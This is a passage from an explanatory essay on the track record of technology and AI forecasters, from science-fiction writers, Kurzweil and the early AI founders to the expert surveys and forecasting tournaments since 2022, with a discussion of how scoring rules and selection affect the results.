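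Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's poor, and thinks together they did about as well as one might expect of thoughtful people who were not trying very hard. He has a stake in this conclusion, because he argues elsewhere that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics of that view say nobody can foresee such things. But he published the full tables, so sceptics can check the grading, and Arb offered to pay readers for each correction.

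Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein seem to have differed in skill. Heinlein got one of his 17 difficult predictions right, while the other two together got 24 out of 45, and luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap that large. Their education also differed. Asimov had a doctorate in chemistry, Clarke had a degree in mathematics and physics, and Heinlein had trained as a naval officer. Clarke did slightly better than Asimov overall and on difficult predictions, but Asimov did better on technology. Three people are far too few to test whether a credential matters, since any trait that Heinlein lacked and the other two shared would appear to explain his score.

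The exact percentages depend on judgment calls. Counting all 14 of Asimov's ambiguous predictions as wrong would lower his overall score to 35%, and counting them all as right would raise it to 56%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scores therefore mainly measure whether things happened, which is the part of forecasting that Fye and colleagues found experts were better at.

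Hindsight may also have influenced the difficulty ratings. Arb's graders knew what had happened, and their label for the highest difficulty was "prescient", a word people normally use for predictions that came true. If this led them to call successes difficult and failures merely odd, the scores on difficult predictions are too high. Knowing the outcome can also make a success look obvious, which would make those scores too low.

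### One forecaster, several scores

Grading rules have made an even bigger difference to the reputation of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author best known for forecasting human-level AI by 2029. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions about 2009. By his own count, 127 of 147 were correct, or 86%. He has also counted 102 of 108 as correct, or 94%.

Other graders were much less generous. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong (not the J. Scott Armstrong who proposed the seer-sucker theory) recruited volunteers to judge 172 predictions from the book. The table compares the results. A prediction counts as right if the grader called it true or weakly true. The rows don't add up to 100% because graders could also say they were unable to decide.

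| Grader | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions | 86% | 14% |
| Stuart Armstrong, ten predictions chosen at random | 50% | 40% |
| Nine volunteers he recruited | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 30% | 57% |

The two groups of volunteers graded the same book on the same five-point scale, and neither was grading its own work, yet their results differed by 12 percentage points. A difference of that size between two forecasters could therefore be due entirely to who graded them.

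Some of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from timing. His 127 successes include 12 that he called "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Counting these as misses lowers his score from 86% to 78%. Scorers can reasonably disagree about how to count such near misses. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and still succeed.

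How a grader divides the text into predictions can matter more. The totals of 108, 147 and 172 suggest that people counted differently. Suppose a book contains 12 unrelated predictions, nine of which come true, and two groups of four predictions, each group depending on an invention that never arrives. Counting each group as one failure gives nine right out of 14, or 64%, while counting every prediction separately gives nine out of 20, or 45%.

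Splitting a prediction into parts can also raise a score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first part false and the second true. Almost anyone would have predicted the second part, but it counts as much as a correct forecast of something surprising.

Scorers can also disagree about what words such as "common" and "typical" mean, or about which technologies exist and how widely they are used. Readers who discussed the results pointed out that volunteers may not have heard of a new product, while Kurzweil may have believed that technologies were more widespread than they were. Either mistake would widen the gap even if everyone scored honestly.

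Stuart Armstrong calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. He argues that many of the predictions were specific and that being right 30% of the time would still be well above chance. But nobody knows the chance rate, which is also the problem with the textbook's remark about Wise. The 86% figure is Kurzweil's own score for his predictions, and self-assigned scores like this deserve little weight as evidence of accuracy.

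Kurzweil's forecasts were also less accurate over a longer horizon. Karnofsky reports that in assessments of the predictions from his 1999 book, about as many of those for 2009 were true as false, but among those for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Someone who judged Kurzweil by his ten-year forecasts would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of his twenty-year ones.

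These counts don't include anyone else's answers to the same questions. One reader of Stuart Armstrong's results remembered reading Kurzweil's predictions as a high school student in 1999 and marking in the book's margins which ones seemed right. If that copy turns up, it could show whether a teenager could tell Kurzweil's good predictions from his bad ones.

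## Early predictions of human-level AI

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is one of dozens that scientists, futurists and journalists have published since the 1950s. Some of the earliest came from the founders of AI research, who had the best credentials on the subject. Several of them expected machines to match people within a few decades. Their best-known critic was a philosopher with no background in computing.

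### Simon and Minsky

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, gave a talk with four predictions he had made with his colleague Allen Newell. Within ten years, a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. Most theories in psychology would also take the form of computer programs by then. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) adds that both men later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and that Simon also won a Nobel prize. The awards came in 1975 and 1978, after the deadline had passed without a computer champion or an important new theorem, so they were clearly given for something other than forecasting.

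Computers took 40 years instead of the predicted ten to beat the world chess champion, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. They also produced important new theorems decades later than predicted, and most psychological theories still aren't computer programs. When a philosopher asked Simon for a reference, in an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

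Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He wrote it in 1960 and reprinted it in a 1965 book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many such quotations to their sources and found that this one sounds less extreme in context. Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unstructured problem and serving customers face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, praises the essay as a vision of the machine-aided economy of the late twentieth century. Simon was badly wrong about what machines could do by 1980 but much better at predicting which jobs people would still have. Wise found the opposite pattern,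 that forecasters predict technology better than its effects.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961, aged 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." This had not happened when he died in 2016, but the word "may" makes the statement hard to call wrong. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". That prediction was clearly wrong if a generation is at most 30 years.

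Minsky may never have made his most notorious prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser has little faith in the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot as fit to explore the moon when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had expected an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. But Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing that range before 1981, and people tend to misremember their own forecasts in their favour.

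### Dreyfus's case against the founders

The critic Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND released the report over the objections of Newell and Simon. Dreyfus described a repeating pattern in which researchers solved some easy problems, announced that the hard ones would soon follow, and then got stuck. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A geometry program had won praise for a proof that great mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around AD 300.

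Dreyfus argued that people grasp a situation as a whole before working out the details, and that digital computers can't. A chess program, for example, needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is possible, and judging these can require knowing which other pieces are in danger. A program with a crude definition will play badly, while one that tries to take everything into account will get stuck in a loop. People avoid the loop by making the definition only as precise as the move requires.

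He therefore sorted mental tasks by how well computers could do them. He thought that simple games and routine logic were suitable for computers, that complex formal problems were suitable "to only a small extent", and that everyday tasks involving context were "totally intractable". The table compares his view of five tasks with what happened.

| Task | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
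| Chess | Small extent | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Small extent | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, in 2016 |
| Proving theorems in complex mathematics | Small extent | AI was proving new research-level theorems by 2026 |
| Translating natural language | Intractable | In everyday use by the 2010s |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Intractable | Programs rivalled people at labelling photographs by about 2015 |

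Dreyfus was right for decades and then wrong about all five. His report would have served someone deciding in 1965 what to fund for the next 20 years, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge what digital computers could ever do. He wrote that they were near the limit of what they could achieve, and that further progress would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

That last phrase was closer to the truth than the table suggests. Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a machine whose individual components had no simple, easily described function. Today's neural networks largely fit that description, and they learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers write. But they run on digital chips, which Dreyfus had ruled out.

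Dreyfus made at least one smaller error of the same kind. According to *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a hostile reply by Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert, he suggested in 1967 that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against human players.

### Whom a reader in 1965 would have believed

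Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. The organisers included Minsky, Shannon and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer. In their proposal, they expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the organisers should, by all reasonable measures, have been much more reliable than Dreyfus, whom they class as an intelligent outsider, but that Dreyfus proved more reliable.

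Muehlhauser nearly made the same mistake half a century later, expecting little from Dreyfus's report because Dreyfus was a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading it, he judged that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to the report, and had often misrepresented it when they did. Readers would have done better here to follow Goldman's advice and notice whether experts answered each other's objections than to compare credentials.

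This is still a single, selected case. Armstrong and colleagues chose five famous predictions to study, and Dreyfus is famous partly because he turned out to be right about his contemporaries. The librarian Mortimer Taube, who was as much an outsider as Dreyfus, attacked AI in 1961, four years before him. Muehlhauser gave up on Taube's book after four chapters because the arguments were so poor. Taube based one of them on a theorem about the limits of formal systems, without explaining why the same limits would not apply to brains.

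The insiders also disagreed with each other, so a reader who trusted only eminent computer scientists would still have had to choose between them. Shannon had as much standing as Simon or Minsky, but he told a panel in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought had "met with but qualified success". In 1963 he wrote that, without a breakthrough in neurophysiology, he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two, a forecast that proved about right.

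### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

A few famous people's predictions can't show whether experts in general did better than others, so researchers have studied larger samples. In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The paper classifies 62 of them as expert predictions and 33 as non-expert.

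The expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions", and readers have often repeated this as proof that AI expertise is worthless for forecasting AI.

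In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts showed that the comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and both authors agreed. The public data had no column for who was an expert, but one column recorded how each person had reached the prediction. It had eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority", and someone had apparently taken this to mean that the person was an expert. But it seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts.

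As a result, Kurzweil, the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks, and two other well-known predictors were each counted once as an expert and once as a non-expert. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article, was counted as an expert.

Mixing groups in this way hides differences between them. If 80% of the "expert" predictions came from experts, but so did 50% of the "non-expert" ones, a true gap of 20 years between the groups' average dates would shrink to six years. These percentages are invented, since Grace didn't have time to reclassify everyone. She found about ten clearly doubtful entries among the 95 and another 30 that were doubtful for other reasons.

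Armstrong supplied replacement figures that sort the predictions by who made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers working on general AI gave much earlier dates for human-level AI than other AI researchers did, and their predictions resembled those of futurists, although Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". Perhaps the general AI researchers knew more about the subject, or perhaps people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose it as a career.

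Some of the original findings don't depend on the misread column. Predictions often differed by 50 years or more, so many of them must be badly wrong. The data also didn't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Both the original comparison and the corrected one measured how similar the groups' predictions were, not how accurate they were.

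Armstrong and colleagues had already repeated the finding in their 2014 paper by the time Grace corrected the error. They added that the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predicted dates and 27 for non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) also listed the finding among reasons to distrust AI predictions, but included a warning, absent from the 2012 and 2014 papers, that errors in the analysis put it in doubt.

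### Who gets into the record

The database also relies heavily on a few sources, which matters for judging acquaintance as a signal. Muehlhauser examined 65 predictions in an edited version and found that 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit set of futurists who talked to each other from the 1990s on, and 23 from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the database worked with an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, so they may have collected the predictions that were easiest for them to find. If the errors in any two of the futurists' 18 predictions correlated at 0.5, the average of all 18 would be about as informative as the average of two independent ones.

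Published predictions may also come disproportionately from optimists. Most early AI papers don't mention how soon human-level AI might arrive, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason to write about it. Surveys reduce this bias because they include people who would never have volunteered a date.

The earliest known survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field (Michie 1973, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*). About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Two years before the survey, *Life* had reported that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among researchers.

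Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer in Michie's survey, 50 years, was a longer wait than researchers predicted in almost all later surveys. She adds that far more people answered this survey than made the eleven other predictions in the database from before 1980. The idea that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic thus rests on a small number of people who made optimistic predictions in public.

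Selection could easily make researchers seem more optimistic about human-level AI than they were. If 27% of the field expected it within 20 years, and those researchers were four times as likely as their colleagues to publish a date, they would account for about 60% of the published predictions. AI Impacts guesses that relying on voluntary statements instead of surveys moves the median date earlier by less than a decade, and that relying on already optimistic groups moves it earlier by about two decades.

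However, the survey may also have differed from the founders' predictions because it came later. By 1972, researchers had seen 15 years of disappointing results since Simon's talk, and some of the founders had become more cautious too. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* also notes that the paper gives few details about how the poll was done. Researchers are also not always candid about timing. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference that Michie attended and argues that participants were disingenuous when they claimed it was too early to speculate about AI's effects on society.

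### Do citations and seniority change the answer?

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported a much larger survey, of people selected by credentials, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2016 they asked everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 researchers (21%) who replied gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

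Neither citations nor years in the field predicted the date a researcher gave for human-level AI (the p-values were 0.45 and 0.47). If highly cited and little-cited researchers give the same spread of dates, neither group can turn out to be more accurate, whenever human-level AI arrives.

The estimates suggest that if a typical researcher expected to wait 40 years for human-level AI, one whose citations were a standard deviation higher would expect to wait about 36, though anything from 28 to 47 years is compatible with the data. The evidence is therefore too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between more-cited and less-cited researchers, but there is no sign of a large one.

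Where researchers had studied as undergraduates made a much bigger difference. The combined forecast was 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America. One group will probably prove considerably more accurate than the other, but few people would have thought to choose between AI forecasters by where they earned their first degree.

The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers who were asked how long it would take for human-level AI to have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years, while those who were asked for the chance of it arriving within 40 years answered 30%. When the survey asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast rose from 45 years to 122, although the two questions are logically similar. If researchers had firm knowledge of when human-level AI would arrive,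 rephrasing the question should not have changed their answers so much.

Their shorter-term forecasts held up better at first. The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, which Levermore (2023) checked in February 2023. He judged that ten had happened, close to the nine or so that the researchers' forecasts implied. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score would have been about 0.27 if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to take two-thirds as long.

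Six of the ten milestones came early. The researchers had not expected an even chance of reaching them until 2026. The six included writing good Python code, transcribing speech as well as people do, and answering open-ended questions. Others were late. In Levermore's judgment, AI still could not fold laundry as well as people or beat the best players at *Angry Birds*, though the researchers had expected even odds on both within six years.

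The researchers were most cautious about mathematics. They predicted an even chance that within 50 years, by 2066, AI could devise and prove theorems worthy of top journals. That date looks much too late, since AI was already proving new research-level theorems by 2026. Armstrong and Sotala had warned in 2012 that the timing of advances that depend on new insights is hard to predict, citing the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an example.

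Levermore scored only the median forecast, so his results don't show whether senior or highly cited researchers did better on the milestones. Grace and colleagues had pointed out that the milestones could test individual experts. They had also already collected citation counts, and matching these with each expert's answers would directly test whether credentials signal accurate AI forecasts.

### Scoring a date that has not arrived

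The main prediction is harder to score, partly because people disagree about what would fulfil it. AI Impacts gives the example of two researchers who were asked the same interview question about human-level AI. Pei Wang took the term to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do. Nils Nilsson took it to mean one that could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. The first machine could exist decades before or after the second. A fair scorer would choose a definition before checking whose predictions score best, or publish the results under several definitions.

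Even with an agreed definition, scoring too early favours forecasters who expect a long wait. Suppose one forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance by 2025, 60% by 2035 and 90% by 2045, and a more cautious one gives 5%, 20% and 50%. The table shows their Brier scores at different stages.

| Questions scored | Early forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 only, AI not yet here | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
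| All three years, if AI arrives in 2030 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| All three years, if AI arrives in 2050 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If one forecaster predicts human-level AI by 2025 and a more cautious one predicts a much later date, the cautious forecaster has the better record once 2025 passes without it. This is true even if AI then arrives in 2030 and the early forecast proves closer. Similarly, a forecaster who says human-level AI will never arrive can't be proved wrong until it does. For this reason, Hubert Dreyfus's skepticism about computer chess looked correct for about three decades.

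Because the arrival year of human-level AI is uncertain, the table assumes seven different years in turn and ranks the forecasters for each, to show whether the order changes. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, predicted in 1970 that a machine far surpassing any human would arrive around 1994. In 1962 he had guessed 1978, so choosing which of his dates to score requires judgment. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted what he called an Omega point for 2040. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is for a computer that passes the Turing test by conversing like a person. The table treats all of these as dates for human-level AI, which is a loose reading because the forecasters predicted different things.

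| Forecaster and year of forecast | Predicted date | Error if AI arrives in 2030 | Error if AI arrives in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | 1994 | 36 years | 66 years |
| Median in Michie's survey, 1972 | 2022 | 8 years | 38 years |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | 1 year | 31 years |
| Schmidhuber, 2007 | 2040 | 10 years | 20 years |
| Researchers from Asia, 2016 | 2046 | 16 years | 14 years |
| All researchers surveyed, 2016 | 2061 | 31 years | 1 year |
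| Researchers from North America, 2016 | 2090 | 60 years | 30 years |

The ranking depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives. Kurzweil ranks first if it arrives in 2030 and fifth if it arrives in 2060, while the full group of surveyed researchers moves from fifth to first. The midpoint between Kurzweil's date and the later date from the 2016 survey is 2045, so Kurzweil's will be closer only if human-level AI arrives before then. Anyone who calls either of them the better forecaster today is therefore predicting whether it will arrive before or after 2045.

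When two predicted dates for human-level AI have both passed without it, the later one will be closer to the true date, whenever that is. The median forecast in Michie's survey will therefore be closer than Simon's twenty-year forecast, Minsky's 1967 forecast, and Good's forecast, which was made only two years before the survey. The founders were far better known than most of the survey's respondents, but their forecasts were less accurate.

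## Forecasts of AI progress scored since 2022

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive may go unscored for decades, but narrower questions about AI can be answered within a few years, such as what score the best system will reach on a mathematics test or how much money AI companies will earn. Since 2022, researchers have put such questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and enough answers are now known to compare the groups.

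### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters had mostly earned their title by forecasting world politics, so they had strong track records but not necessarily training in these subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

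The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that chance could explain. If scores follow bell curves, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time.

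A comparison sample of educated laypeople scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. If the two samples varied equally, a random participant would beat a random layperson about 90% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect effort, since the participants had months to think and were offered a reward for accuracy.

Yet individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a forecast of no change or a simple extension of the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors these simple methods. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend extension.

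The two groups differed much more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks (standard tests) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
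| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Since the two groups were about equally accurate overall, the superforecasters were presumably more accurate than the experts on other subjects. Someone who wanted advice about AI in 2022 would have done better to ask the AI experts, but the overall scores don't show this.

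### The Olympiad under two scoring rules

The size of the experts' lead over the superforecasters on the Olympiad question depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the experts get (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 and the superforecasters get (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is −ln(p), where p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better under both rules.

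| Rule | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap | Score for answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.835 | 0.955 | 0.119 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic | 2.45 | 3.77 | 1.32 | 0.69 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores use different units, so the losses are easier to compare by how readily the superforecasters could make them up. Suppose they gave 80% to another event that happened, and the experts gave it 60%. The superforecasters would gain 0.12 under the Brier score, enough to cancel the whole loss. Under the logarithmic score they would gain 0.29, and would need between four and five such questions to cancel the loss.

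The two scoring rules give different results because the Brier penalty on one question can't exceed 1, and both groups were close to that. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and the difference between the groups' penalties depends on the ratio of their probabilities, which was almost four to one. That ratio matters to anyone who bets on a forecast. A bookmaker who trusted the superforecasters would have offered about 42 to 1 against an AI gold by 2025, and one who trusted the experts between 10 and 11 to 1. On a £1 bet, the first bookmaker would have lost four times as much.

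This is still only one event. If AI had won its first gold a year later, the superforecasters would have had the better score for 2025 under both rules. There is a similar gap on one question for 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

### Better knowledge or a lean towards fast progress?

The AI experts may have understood AI better, or they may have expected fast progress in general and happened to be right. Their odds on each of the four outcomes were between 2.7 and 4.3 times the superforecasters' odds. A general tendency to expect fast progress would produce a fairly steady ratio across outcomes, but so would better knowledge of a trend behind all four.

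On the climate questions, the experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but this time they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. These results make it more plausible that the experts lean toward expecting progress.

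The climate experts and the AI experts were presumably different people, so this would have to be a bias that specialists in many fields share. That is plausible if fields attract optimists, as general AI may have. A listener can't correct for it by choosing the most senior specialist, because that person may have spent the longest among like-minded colleagues.

Other evidence suggests that AI researchers learned something as well. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters guessed too low, but by the second year machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still guessed too low. A constant bias would not explain the researchers' improvement. However, Steinhardt's questions included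 the MATH benchmark, so his results and the tournament's partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

Experts have also overestimated what AI could do. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR allowed AI tools on about half of the tasks, chosen at random. Economists had predicted that the tools would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%. The programmers expected a cut of 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

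The programmers, who knew the work best, made the smallest error, but they too wrongly expected AI to save them time. Experience in the trial did not correct them, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR estimated that programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered the figure unreliable, partly because some programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The experts may therefore have predicted a real speedup too early, but an employer who relied on their forecasts for 2025 would still have been disappointed.

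### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI, surveyed people on what they expected the state of AI to be a year later. Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results. The table compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

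| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
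| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

A no-change forecast, which beat individual forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament, would have been less accurate than the median forecast on six of these seven questions. It would have been more accurate only on public opinion, which hardly changed. How well forecasters compare with a simple rule therefore depends a good deal on how quickly the things they forecast are changing.

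The respondents who gave 80% ranges also had a realistic sense of their own uncertainty. Across the seven questions, their ranges contained the outcome about 77% of the time, varying from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. That is far better than the 36% finance chiefs achieved when forecasting the stock market. But only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

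For FrontierMath forecasts, the date of the forecast probably affected accuracy more than any credential did. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. Someone who answered in January therefore had a large advantage over an equally able person who answered in early December.

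The survey could help test whether experience in AI improves forecasts. About 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and a fifth of those, roughly 60 people, had more than five years of it. Roughly 115 respondents had none. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) plots the forecasts by level of experience, but Epoch AI's analysis of accuracy doesn't divide the scores that way, so it provides no evidence on whether experience helps.

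Epoch AI compared people by when they expected machines to outperform workers at every task. Those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny, since scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and chance would produce one at least as large 39% of the time. One explanation is that people who expect full automation later don't always expect slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, for example, expects full automation to take decades partly because he thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of how close it is.

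In the Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. A good short-term record is therefore little help in settling disagreements about long-term risks, because accurate forecasters are on both sides.

### Which forecasters get named

Five well-known forecasters finished in the top tenth of the 2025 survey. Epoch AI reports that Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came 3rd and that Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of the project's own staff: Jonas Vollmer (10th out of 413), Thomas Larsen (16th) and Daniel Kokotajlo (41st).

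A writer who picks names from a finished leaderboard will naturally mention the ones near the top, and with 50 well-known people on the list, luck alone would put about five in the top tenth. The chance of all five of these names landing there by luck would be about 1 in 100,000 only if someone had picked them before the results were known.

The AI Futures Project's selection is less worrying, because it named every staff member who took part and agreed to be named alongside their forecasts. If they agreed when they submitted their answers, they could not have known how accurate their forecasts would be. Eli Lifland, also of the project, kept his own result anonymous because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method.

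Their success doesn't seem to come simply from expecting fast progress either. They did particularly well on Cybench, where AI improved faster than the median respondent expected, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than the median respondent expected. All three overestimated progress on their worst question, which was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two. They may have had an advantage, though, because their organisation helped to create the survey around the developments it considers most important.

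Kokotajlo's rank also understates how well he did, because he answered before the o3 announcement. He came 8th of the 138 people who did so. His record is a reason to listen to him about next year's benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence for his prediction to Patel that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, since respondents who gave early dates scored about the same as those who gave late ones.

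### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, called LEAP, of 339 experts whom policymakers would likely consult, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute surveys them every month and asks superforecasters and the public the same questions.

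The experts disagree a great deal. Differences between individuals account for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. But computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups, and the differences between the groups were rarely statistically significant. Knowing the experts' professions will therefore be little help in telling which of them are more accurate.

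Some early forecasts can already be compared with events. The table gives each group's median.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
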